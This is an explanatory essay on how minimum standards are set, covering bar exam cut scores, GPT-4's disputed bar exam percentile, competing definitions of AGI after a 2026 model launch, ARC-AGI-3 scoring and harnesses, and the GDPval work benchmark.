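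Popham replied in the same year that a standard can depend on judgment without being capricious. "Arbitrary" can describe any decision that somebody has to make, or only one made for no good reason. A panel that knows the work, follows a set procedure and explains its decision is arbitrary only in the first sense. The philosopher Michael Scriven also defended standards, arguing that having none does more harm than having arbitrary ones. Dorn, in *Cut scores and democracy*, reads Popham and Scriven as defending cut scores by their usefulness in improving schools, although he isn't sure this is entirely fair to them.

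Scriven's point is much stronger for a licence than for a school test. A school district can follow Glass's advice and watch whether reading scores rise, but a law graduate needs to know whether she may take clients, and the state can't answer that by comparing this year's candidates with last year's.

According to Cizek, the dispute left more specialists willing to give up the idea that there is a true cut score to discover. Michael Kane, for example, separated the performance standard, the lowest level of performance adequate for some purpose, from the passing score that puts it into practice. People who disagree about a cut score may therefore disagree about how well a new lawyer must perform, or they may agree on that and disagree about which score shows it.

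### Five pass marks for the same exam

In 2026 eight jurisdictions, including Minnesota, required a score of 260 to pass, according to NCBE. New York and twelve others required 266, and Texas and seventeen others required 270. Indiana required 264 and Michigan 268. A graduate who scores 265 therefore meets Minnesota's minimum for competence but not New York's. If she took the exam in New York, she may still be able to use her score in Minnesota, according to The Bar Examiner's *Minimum Passing UBE Score, by Jurisdiction*.

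Small differences between states' pass marks affect many candidates. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) puts the average score for first-time candidates at 287.6, and its results imply a standard deviation of about 34. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly 9 percent of first-time candidates would pass in Minnesota but fail in Texas.

Some reasons for choosing a pass mark have little to do with what lawyers must be able to do. When Oklahoma adopted the exam, its Supreme Court voted six to three for 264 and defended the choice partly by pointing to neighbouring states, whose pass marks were 260, 266 and 270. Oklahoma has since lowered its mark to 260. According to NCBE, North Carolina and Oregon lowered their pass marks for a few sittings during the pandemic. The pandemic may have made it harder to prepare for the exam, but it didn't reduce what clients need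 from a lawyer.

Connecticut, Illinois and Iowa all required 266 on the old exam in 2025. For the new exam, NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists 616 for Connecticut, 620 for Illinois and 610 for Iowa. NCBE treats those scores as equivalent to 266, 270 and 260 on the old exam, so the three states no longer have the same minimum.

NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends 610 to 620, which corresponds exactly to the states' existing range of 260 to 270. The recommendation drew on the workshop, the results of people who took both exams, and what NCBE's *Recommended Passing Score Range for the NextGen UBE* (2025) calls "policy considerations". Because NCBE combined all this evidence before it published a range, the match alone is weak support for either the old pass marks or the new ones, though the panel may have independently confirmed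 that the old ones were about right.

A score on the current exam also depends partly on the other candidates. As Martínez describes it, graders first rank a sample of essays by quality, and the examiners later adjust the essay marks to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. If everybody wrote better essays next year but did no better on the multiple-choice questions, the essay scores would hardly change.

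The state differences support Glass's claim that nobody has found the minimum for a lawyer. They also fit Popham's view, because states may have reasons to choose different pass marks. A state that is short of lawyers, for example, might accept a greater risk of licensing a weak lawyer. The range of 10 points on a 400-point scale is narrow compared with the gap between Andrews and Hecht's two methods, but states that copy their neighbours would have similar pass marks even if all of them were wrong. Glass went further and said that licensing pass marks have almost nothing to do with competence. Testing that claim requires looking at how lawyers do their work.

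### Do higher scorers make better lawyers?

David Faigman, the head of a law school in San Francisco, asked Richard Trachok, who chaired Nevada's bar examiners, whether California's lawyers were better than New York's just because California had a higher pass mark. Neither had any evidence, so they arranged a study, according to McDonald Carano, Trachok's law firm.

The researchers invited all 1,414 lawyers who had recently joined the Nevada bar, and 37 percent took part. Supervisors, colleagues and judges rated them on skills such as legal reasoning, finding the relevant facts and writing clearly. *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) reported that neither multiple-choice nor essay scores were much related to the ratings. Faigman and Trachok, in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), called the relation for multiple-choice scores "negligible, although positive".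 Judges' ratings correlated modestly with scores on the written parts.

Faigman and Trachok concluded that the profession had been wrong to rely on the bar exam alone. The result is good evidence against treating a lawyer who scored 320 as better than one who scored 290. It is weaker evidence about the minimum, because everyone in the study had eventually passed. People who never passed had no legal work to rate, and this range restriction probably makes the relation between scores and ratings look weaker than it would be among all candidates. The lawyers also suggested their own raters, who may have been generous to weak and strong lawyers alike.

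An older study avoided the first problem by testing people before anyone knew whether they had passed. In Klein (1983), *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*, 485 applicants took both the bar exam and a two-day test of basic oral and written legal tasks. The two measured "similar but not identical skills". This supports the exam to some extent, although the study compared it with another test rather than with a year of practice.

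Excess of Democracy, the blog of the law professor Derek Muller, summarizes two studies of bar results and later discipline. In Tennessee, Jeffrey Kinsler found that lawyers who had needed more attempts to pass were more likely to be disciplined, including for incompetence and lack of diligence. In California, Muller and Robert Anderson found that lower bar scores were associated with discipline. But American states discipline only about one lawyer in 400 each year, often for misconduct that a legal exam doesn't test, so discipline records are a weak measure of ordinary competence.

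*Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) argues that higher pass marks reduce the share of racial and ethnic minorities among a state's lawyers and make it harder for people to get legal help. California lowered its mark in 2020 from 144 to 139 on the scale of the multiple-choice section, where New York's was 133.

Bar examiners don't claim that the exam predicts a successful career. According to an article in The Bar Examiner, NCBE's magazine, lawyers also fail because they are disorganized, miss deadlines, drink too much or lie, and an exam can't be expected to catch this. The examiners therefore don't judge the exam by how licensed lawyers perform later. This is a reasonable defence of testing legal knowledge, but it makes it very hard to tell whether 266 is a better minimum than 260.

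### GPT-4 takes the exam

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model, and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice section and 140 on the written parts. OpenAI reported that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th percentile. Newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4.

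Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find out where the percentile came from. NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the exam, and OpenAI gave no source for this one in its technical report, although it explained how it had calculated most of the others. The closest match was a chart for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

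Martínez then compared the same score with those of other groups. For first-time candidates and people who passed, he estimated the score's rank from published averages and pass rates, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| GPT-4 compared with | Passes at 270? | Percentile overall | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | yes | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
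| July candidates | yes | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | yes | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | yes | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score of 298 would have passed in every jurisdiction that used the exam. Its rank depends on which group of test-takers it is compared with, and varies most on the written parts. There, GPT-4 scored higher than most of the February candidates but lower than about 85 percent of the people who went on to become lawyers.

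Even the cut score affects the last row, because a lower one lets more of the weaker candidates pass. Martínez estimates that GPT-4 would stand at about the 46th percentile among people who passed if the pass mark were 270, the 48th if it were 266, and the 52nd if it were 260. A state could therefore make GPT-4 look better than its average new lawyer by lowering the pass mark.

Martínez said in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that the most accurate comparison was with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the point was to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. He acknowledges in his paper that the second comparison has a weakness, because candidates gain almost nothing from scoring above the pass mark and many therefore have little reason to aim for more than a safe pass. The researchers who had first tested GPT-4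 rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

The score was also less certain than the announcement implied. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got the same result, but he found problems with the grading of the essays. The graders were lawyers without training in bar exam grading. They used no official marking guide, compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers whose marks were unknown, and knew at first that they were grading a machine. If the essay score was 9 points too high, GPT-4's written work would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates. GPT-4 would also have scored about 8 points lower on the multiple-choice section if it had simply been asked to answer each question, without the original test's more careful instructions.

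Subtracting both the 9 points and the 8 still leaves a score of 281, which is a pass everywhere. The claim that GPT-4 met the minimum is therefore well supported, but the claim that it scored in the top tenth is not.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and would pass the same exam easily, so a pass no longer distinguishes them.

### Licensing tests for people and machines

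The psychologist Phillip Ackerman argues in *Abilities and skills* that tests for licensed occupations are a better way to compare people with AI than intelligence tests are. He wrote the chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that wanted a method for tracking what AI can do.

In Ackerman's view, an intelligence test helps predict how well a person will learn or do a job, but it doesn't show whether the person can already repair a pipe or treat a patient. Such a prediction is of little use for a machine. A robot arm has enormous potential, but it can't do anything without suitable software, and an employer can't tell from its potential whether it can do today's work.

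Licensing tests are directly about the work. New York's exam for barbers covers 14 areas, and haircutting alone includes combing, tapering the nape and trimming the sideburns. Ackerman prefers tests that combine questions with a practical demonstration, because people can know the facts about a task without being able to do it. For example, someone who can write out a Beethoven sonata from memory may not be able to play it. He proposes that the OECD collect such tests from its member countries, have experts group the jobs by the skills they demand, and take a sample from each group.

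Ackerman also warns that these tests measure most precisely around the pass mark, because the licensing body makes its decision there. They can tell competent people from incompetent ones, but they aren't built to tell good practitioners from excellent ones. American airline pilots, for instance, take regular tests to keep their licences, and union agreements require everything except the pass or fail result to be deleted afterwards. To compare experts, he suggests building tests around the rare situations in which skill most affects the outcome.

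His warning applies to GPT-4's bar result. The exam's designers care most about scores near 260 or 270, and a difference between 298 and 330 may have little to do with who would handle a difficult case better.

Another difficulty in giving a machine a test designed for people is that the test leaves out whatever nearly all people can do. Ackerman gives the example of sorting mail. Most adults learn it quickly because they can already read handwriting, but early AI researchers found it a serious challenge. A bar exam similarly doesn't test whether a candidate can remember last week's meeting with a client or notice that a witness is frightened. The state can usually assume that a person who passes has these abilities, but somebody has to test a machine for them separately.

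Human candidates and GPT-4 also take the exam under different conditions. The humans have to leave their books outside, whereas GPT-4 was trained on a vast amount of text, so Martínez compares its exam to an open-book one. Ackerman doubts there is an easy rule for which tools each side should have. A dentist tested without X-rays would do badly at finding cavities, but few patients would choose a dentist by that test. If the question is whether a machine can do a lawyer's work, it makes sense to let both use whatever they would have in the office, and to test them on the tasks lawyers do there.

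## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed minimum standard, but in September 2026 two leaders of the AI industry said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually date the arrival of AGI to about this model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there", though he left others to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

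Neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) from the AGI Society, which publishes a journal and runs a conference on AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says Brockman used an OpenAI definition of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans", but does not quote him using it.

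In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that people turned out to have their own definitions. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was partly predicting how other people would use the term, which a survey could check but a benchmark couldn't.

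In March, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but he didn't mention this definition in September, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Nvidia also had a financial interest in the claim, since it sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in the company. Huang could still be right, but his post gave readers nothing to check. The AI critic Gary Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

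### What Astra would have to show

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* applies this definition to Astra. The definition is close to a job-relative standard, because the abilities that count are the ones the work requires. But it also requires the machine to do the work better than people, which is more than doing the job. A system that did every job in the economy adequately, but a little worse than people and at a hundredth of the cost, would not qualify, even though it would change the economy enormously.

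Applying the charter to Astra would require listing the work done in the economy, deciding whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and comparing Astra, working on its own, with the people who do that work now. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, but Astra works on a computer.

OpenAI's published results are much narrower than the claim that AGI has arrived. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business tasks. The post compares Astra with other AI models, not with workers, so even a score of 100 percent would not show that Astra outperforms people. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on a test drawn from 44 occupations.

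Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the charter's definition itself. She told Information Age that "economically valuable" contains a value judgement, since what work is worth depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Care and ethical judgement may count for little. Her criticism is fair if the charter is read as defining intelligence, but it matters less to someone asking how AI will affect the labour market, since wages are part of that question.

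Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This standard compares AI with people, regardless of whether anybody would pay for its abilities. Because the definition requires versatility, a machine can't make up for failing at ordinary tasks by excelling at difficult ones. Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of expert-level mathematics that almost every well-educated adult would fail. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute in Sydney, nevertheless expects that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He didn't name an example, but if he is right, Astra falls short of this definition.

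Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have a list of ten tasks and would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete. Some of the tasks fit that standard, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours. But very few well-educated adults could complete another of the tasks, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, so a machine could match the reference group as a whole and still fail that task. Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

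Google DeepMind has the most detailed proposal. Its 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework separated how many things a system can do from how well it does them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, turn this into a procedure for measuring a system. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or movement)
- attention
- learning
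- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

The system and a large sample of people take the same tests of each faculty, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The evaluators then calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles, much like ten IQ scores.

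The reference group is a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues chose it because many real tasks depend on knowledge people acquire through schooling. That reason is sensible, but the choice also raises the median because it excludes adults who left school earlier.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a serious weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They don't label any of these profiles AGI, so their scale has no cut score.

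Beating the median person on all ten faculties is also hard for people. Suppose people's scores on each faculty follow a bell curve. If the scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of scores correlated at 0.5, the share would be about one in eleven. Most people would therefore fail a rule that AGI must beat the median on every faculty.

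Nobody can draw up Astra's profile yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good existing tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence.

The society also warns against crediting one model with what two models did together. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. This joint result doesn't show what either model could do alone, so claims about Astra need evidence from its own work.

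### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Much of the argument was about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition covers only learning, which Burnell and colleagues list as one of ten faculties.

The benchmark consists of 135 turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions and have to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same rules into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026), a paper on AI agents in unfamiliar environments, explains that 25 of the games are public, 55 are for tests that the organizers run themselves, and 55 are for a competition.

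The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. An action is any input that affects the state of the game. Reasoning and tool calls are free, according to ARC Prize's documentation, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each move. For every level that the AI completes, *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system that plays the games, gives the official formula:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

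Here h is the human baseline, an action count based on people playing the game for the first time, and a is the number of actions the AI took. The AI scores 100 percent if it matches the baseline and at most 115 percent if it does better. An unfinished level scores zero. Because the ratio is squared, the score falls quickly when the AI needs more actions than people. If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25 percent, even though it was half as efficient as the baseline. The Decoder explains the squaring as a penalty for brute force, or trying everything until something works.

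Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a game has three levels with baselines of 20, 30 and 40 actions, and the AI takes 15, 25 and 50. It reaches the cap of 115 percent on the first two levels and gets (40/50)² = 64 percent on the third:

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1.15 + 3 × 0.64) / 6 = 0.895

Its score for the game is 89.5 percent. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the AI completes, so if the AI never finished level 3, it would get 3/6, or 50 percent. The final result is the average score over all games.

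### From the second-best player to the median

The formula depends heavily on h, and ARC Prize changed how it chooses h in April 2026. Until then the baseline was the second-best of about ten people who had tried the game. ARC Prize had left out the best player so that one exceptional performance wouldn't set the standard. Under the new rule, the baseline for each level is the median of the people who completed it. (With an even number of people, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, takes the upper of the two middle counts, which is slightly easier to match.)

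If the second-best player took 20 actions on that level and the median player took 40, the AI that needed 40 actions scores 25 percent against the second-best player and 100 percent against the median player. The AI goes from far below "human level" to reaching it because the examiners have replaced a very good player with a typical one, even though it plays no better than before.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives reasonable grounds for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the smallest number of actions, so the old baseline could reward luck. ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level's score from 100 to 115 percent, because someone who easily beat the baseline on nearly every level could still fall below 100 percent overall after one poor level.

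The two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for people and for AI. But frontier models were scoring below 1 percent at the time, and an unfinished level gets zero whichever player sets the baseline. A model that finishes nearly every level has much more to gain from an easier baseline. Changing the baseline from the second-best player to the upper-median player makes no difference when only two or three people finish a level, because both are then the same person. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight.

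It is also unclear what "human" means in these numbers. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, by which it means that at least two members of the public beat each one. It recruited the players in San Francisco without selecting for skill at puzzles. All ten players solved one game, but only two of fourteen solved another. ARC Prize's figures for the public games add up to 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42 percent.

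An online commenter, momom2, objected that the baseline excludes everyone who failed and that ARC Prize's paper didn't report the average human score. That average would be well below 100 percent, because people who got stuck would receive zero for the levels they missed. The early comparison of humans at 100 percent with AI below 1 percent therefore exaggerated the gap between AI and a typical person. But a machine that beats the baseline has also done better than the median of the people who succeeded, which is more impressive than beating a typical person.

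### Astra's two scores

Astra scored 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on the same set of games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, kept Astra's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories so it could keep using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks.

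| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra generally did much better at higher reasoning settings. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, the setting hardly mattered. So most of Astra's shortfall at 62.7 percent seems to have come from losing access to that reasoning.

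The comparison with people comes from the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, in which Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average. That run scored 98.6 percent, while the better-known 99.9 percent comes from the run at high effort. Live Science reports that OpenAI changed the figure from 98.6 to 99.9 between a draft for journalists and the published page, and that two Stanford researchers attributed shifting figures of this kind to repeated runs in search of the best score. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's table, and OpenAI states that it reports the maximum at any effort. Picking the best of six settings raises Astra's score by only about a point.

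Whether to use 62.7 or 99.9 percent depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is better for ranking models. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers why she made her last move and doesn't have to rely on notes after having her memory wiped. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That is reasonable to require of a system that is supposed to cope with any conditions, but it is stricter than what is required of the human players.

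Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit it is odd that, by the same logic, a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

Efficiency can also be measured by cost. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 a game, plus $5 for each one they completed, so a firm that needed these puzzles solved would have hired the people. ARC Prize counts actions to measure how much experience a learner needs, and by that measure Astra clearly beat the human players. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to remain a dividing line between humans and AI.

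ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". The games in its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Walsh says that the benchmark tests fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and leaves out much else. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and ARC-AGI-3 covers one such skill, working out small puzzle games. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn in that setting with less experience than people need. The result would also count towards two or three of DeepMind's ten faculties, but it isn't evidence about social cognition.

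### "Human" names no single level

Johnson responded to OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes this objection. People differ by education, culture and access to tools. There is no agreement on which tasks to compare, how to combine the results, or how much time and equipment each side may use. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition.

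A simple answer to part of this objection is to choose a reference group and name it. DeepMind chose adults with upper secondary education, and ARC Prize chose first-time players who completed the level. Readers can dispute either choice, but they know what "human" means. The choice still matters a great deal. GPT-4's bar exam essays outscored those of most February candidates, but those of only about 15 percent of the people who passed. A claim of "human-level" performance is therefore incomplete without a reference group, just as a percentile is.

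The rest of the objection concerns the tasks. Majumdar would define generality relative to a stated mix of tasks, a measure of performance and a limit on resources. For a simple list of tasks, his measure comes down to a weighted average:

G = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p is how well the system does on a task and w is that task's share of the mix. Suppose an AI succeeds at 95 percent of clerical tasks and 40 percent of negotiations. If four fifths of the work is clerical, it scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 84 percent, but if four fifths is negotiation, it scores 51 percent. Anyone who calls this system "general" has assumed a mix, whether or not they say which. Majumdar holds that a claim of AGI that doesn't specify the mix is undefined, which is worse than false, because no evidence could settle it. He also wants the resources stated. Astra's two scores illustrate why, since the games were the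 same and only Astra's access to its earlier reasoning changed.

Majumdar also claims to prove that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into something that isn't one. If each task is scored from 0 to 1, replacing 1 percent of the mix moves the average by at most one percentage point, so a tiny change can reverse the verdict only for a system already very close to the threshold. Any sharp threshold has this effect. On the bar exam, for example, one more wrong answer can make a borderline candidate fail. That sensitivity is a better argument for reporting the score than for giving up on measurement.

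### Humans may not be general either

The word "general" in AGI causes a separate problem. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognizing objects. These abilities seem simple because everyone has them, but engineers find them hard to reproduce. People are poor at many other things but rarely notice, because hardly anyone can do them.

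Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess compared with other humans, but an ordinary computer program can beat him easily. They conclude that he is not objectively good at chess and that people judge him by a human standard without realizing it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument rests on a confusion between general intelligence and universal intelligence. The claim is that a human brain, like a general-purpose computer, could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. It does not require people to do everything well. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have very little of all three resources, so even if the claim is true in principle, a person can master only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks.

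Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "general". Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without limits, while his critics are describing what a person can learn in a lifetime. Employers care about the second meaning, and so does ARC Prize, which counts every action a player takes while learning.

The chess example is weaker. Carlsen no longer counts as good when compared with computers, but this only replaces one reference group with another and doesn't reveal an objective standard. He is like Geach's big flea next to an elephant. A tournament organizer with a job-relative standard wouldn't care about either comparison, since Carlsen plays well enough to win the tournament.

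Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They prefer to measure how fast a system learns new tasks, because a list of everything it should be able to do would never end. That is an advantage over OpenAI's charter. But the new definition still compares machines with humans, and somebody has to decide what is "important", just as with what is economically valuable.

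A definition can also leave humans out. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, defined intelligence by success across all computable environments. That removes the arbitrary reference group, but no system with finite resources could do well in every environment.

### Is there a line to cross?

Some researchers think AGI arrived before Astra. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nature* that human-level intelligence is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced the arrival of AGI in 2023, arguing that language models could do many things nobody had trained them to do. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas now defends this claim by separating generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. On this view,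 AGI arrived with those models because users could ask them to do almost anything, and later models have only become better at it.

This use of the term is coherent and doesn't require a human reference group, but it sets a very low minimum. A system can be general in this sense and still fail at most of what people ask of it, so an employer learns almost nothing from the label. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that language alone isn't enough. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

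Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from less than people do, and wouldn't need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for simple questions. Astra met something like this standard inside the games, where it needed fewer actions than people, but only after training on more text than anyone could read. Whether it meets Bach's standard therefore depends on whether one counts that training.

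Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, thinks that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He and other early researchers expected machines to reach it and keep going. If Goertzel is right, nothing in particular has to happen when a machine overtakes the median adult.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", go further and deny that AGI is a milestone at all. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which everyone could see explode and which affected the world almost at once. They argue that a company's declaration that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on, because no particular level of ability has special consequences. A system's economic effects depend on how firms reorganize their work, train their staff and change their rules, which took decades with electricity. On this view, people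 could identify the first AGI only by looking back at its effects. Brockman also spoke of people looking back on Astra, but he was more willing to predict what they would say.

Narayanan and Kapoor also identify a weakness in the definition in OpenAI's charter. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheaper, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. "Most economically valuable work" would then refer to different work, so a system that met the definition one year could fail it a few years later without getting worse.

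Events after Huang's post partly support them. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 2 percent on the next trading day, although shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15 percent. The economist Basil Halperin told her that interest rates would be a better sign, because investors who expected AGI to greatly speed up growth would push real rates much higher. Astra had little effect on real rates. But this is evidence of what investors expect, and they could be wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that a declaration of AGI would have no significance.

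The comparison with electricity may make the change look slower than it is. Brockman says ChatGPT had about a billion users less than four years after its launch. Asking a chatbot for advice is a smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, but software reaches people much faster than wiring did.

A threshold tied to a particular task can also matter a great deal. Before the launch, OpenAI determined that Astra could reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. According to Axios, OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. It did so without settling whether Astra was smarter than the average human.

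## AI tested on paid work

Another way to judge AI is to give it jobs. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. He would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could "acceptably" perform. His lecture slides list jobs such as meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* points out that Wozniak's coffee test is a special case of the same idea.

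The word "acceptably" sets a minimum, whereas the standard in OpenAI's charter is outperforming people. Nilsson later relaxed the test, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI. Programs would need only the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, even if employers didn't hand any over. That is sensible, since a hospital may keep its receptionists for reasons unrelated to what a machine can do.

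Testing a machine on every human job would be a huge task. In two smaller benchmarks from 2025, AI systems do pieces of paid work and people judge the results.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product, covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. From each sector, it includes about five occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mostly of digital work. The resulting 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, editors, estate agents and police supervisors, together earn $3 trillion a year.

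Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The published results come from a public subset of 220, five for each occupation. One task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and loudspeaker goes, and another is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

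The graders worked in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They compared the expert's product with the AI's, without labels, and judged whether the AI's was better, as good, or worse. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which was which, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally included its own name.

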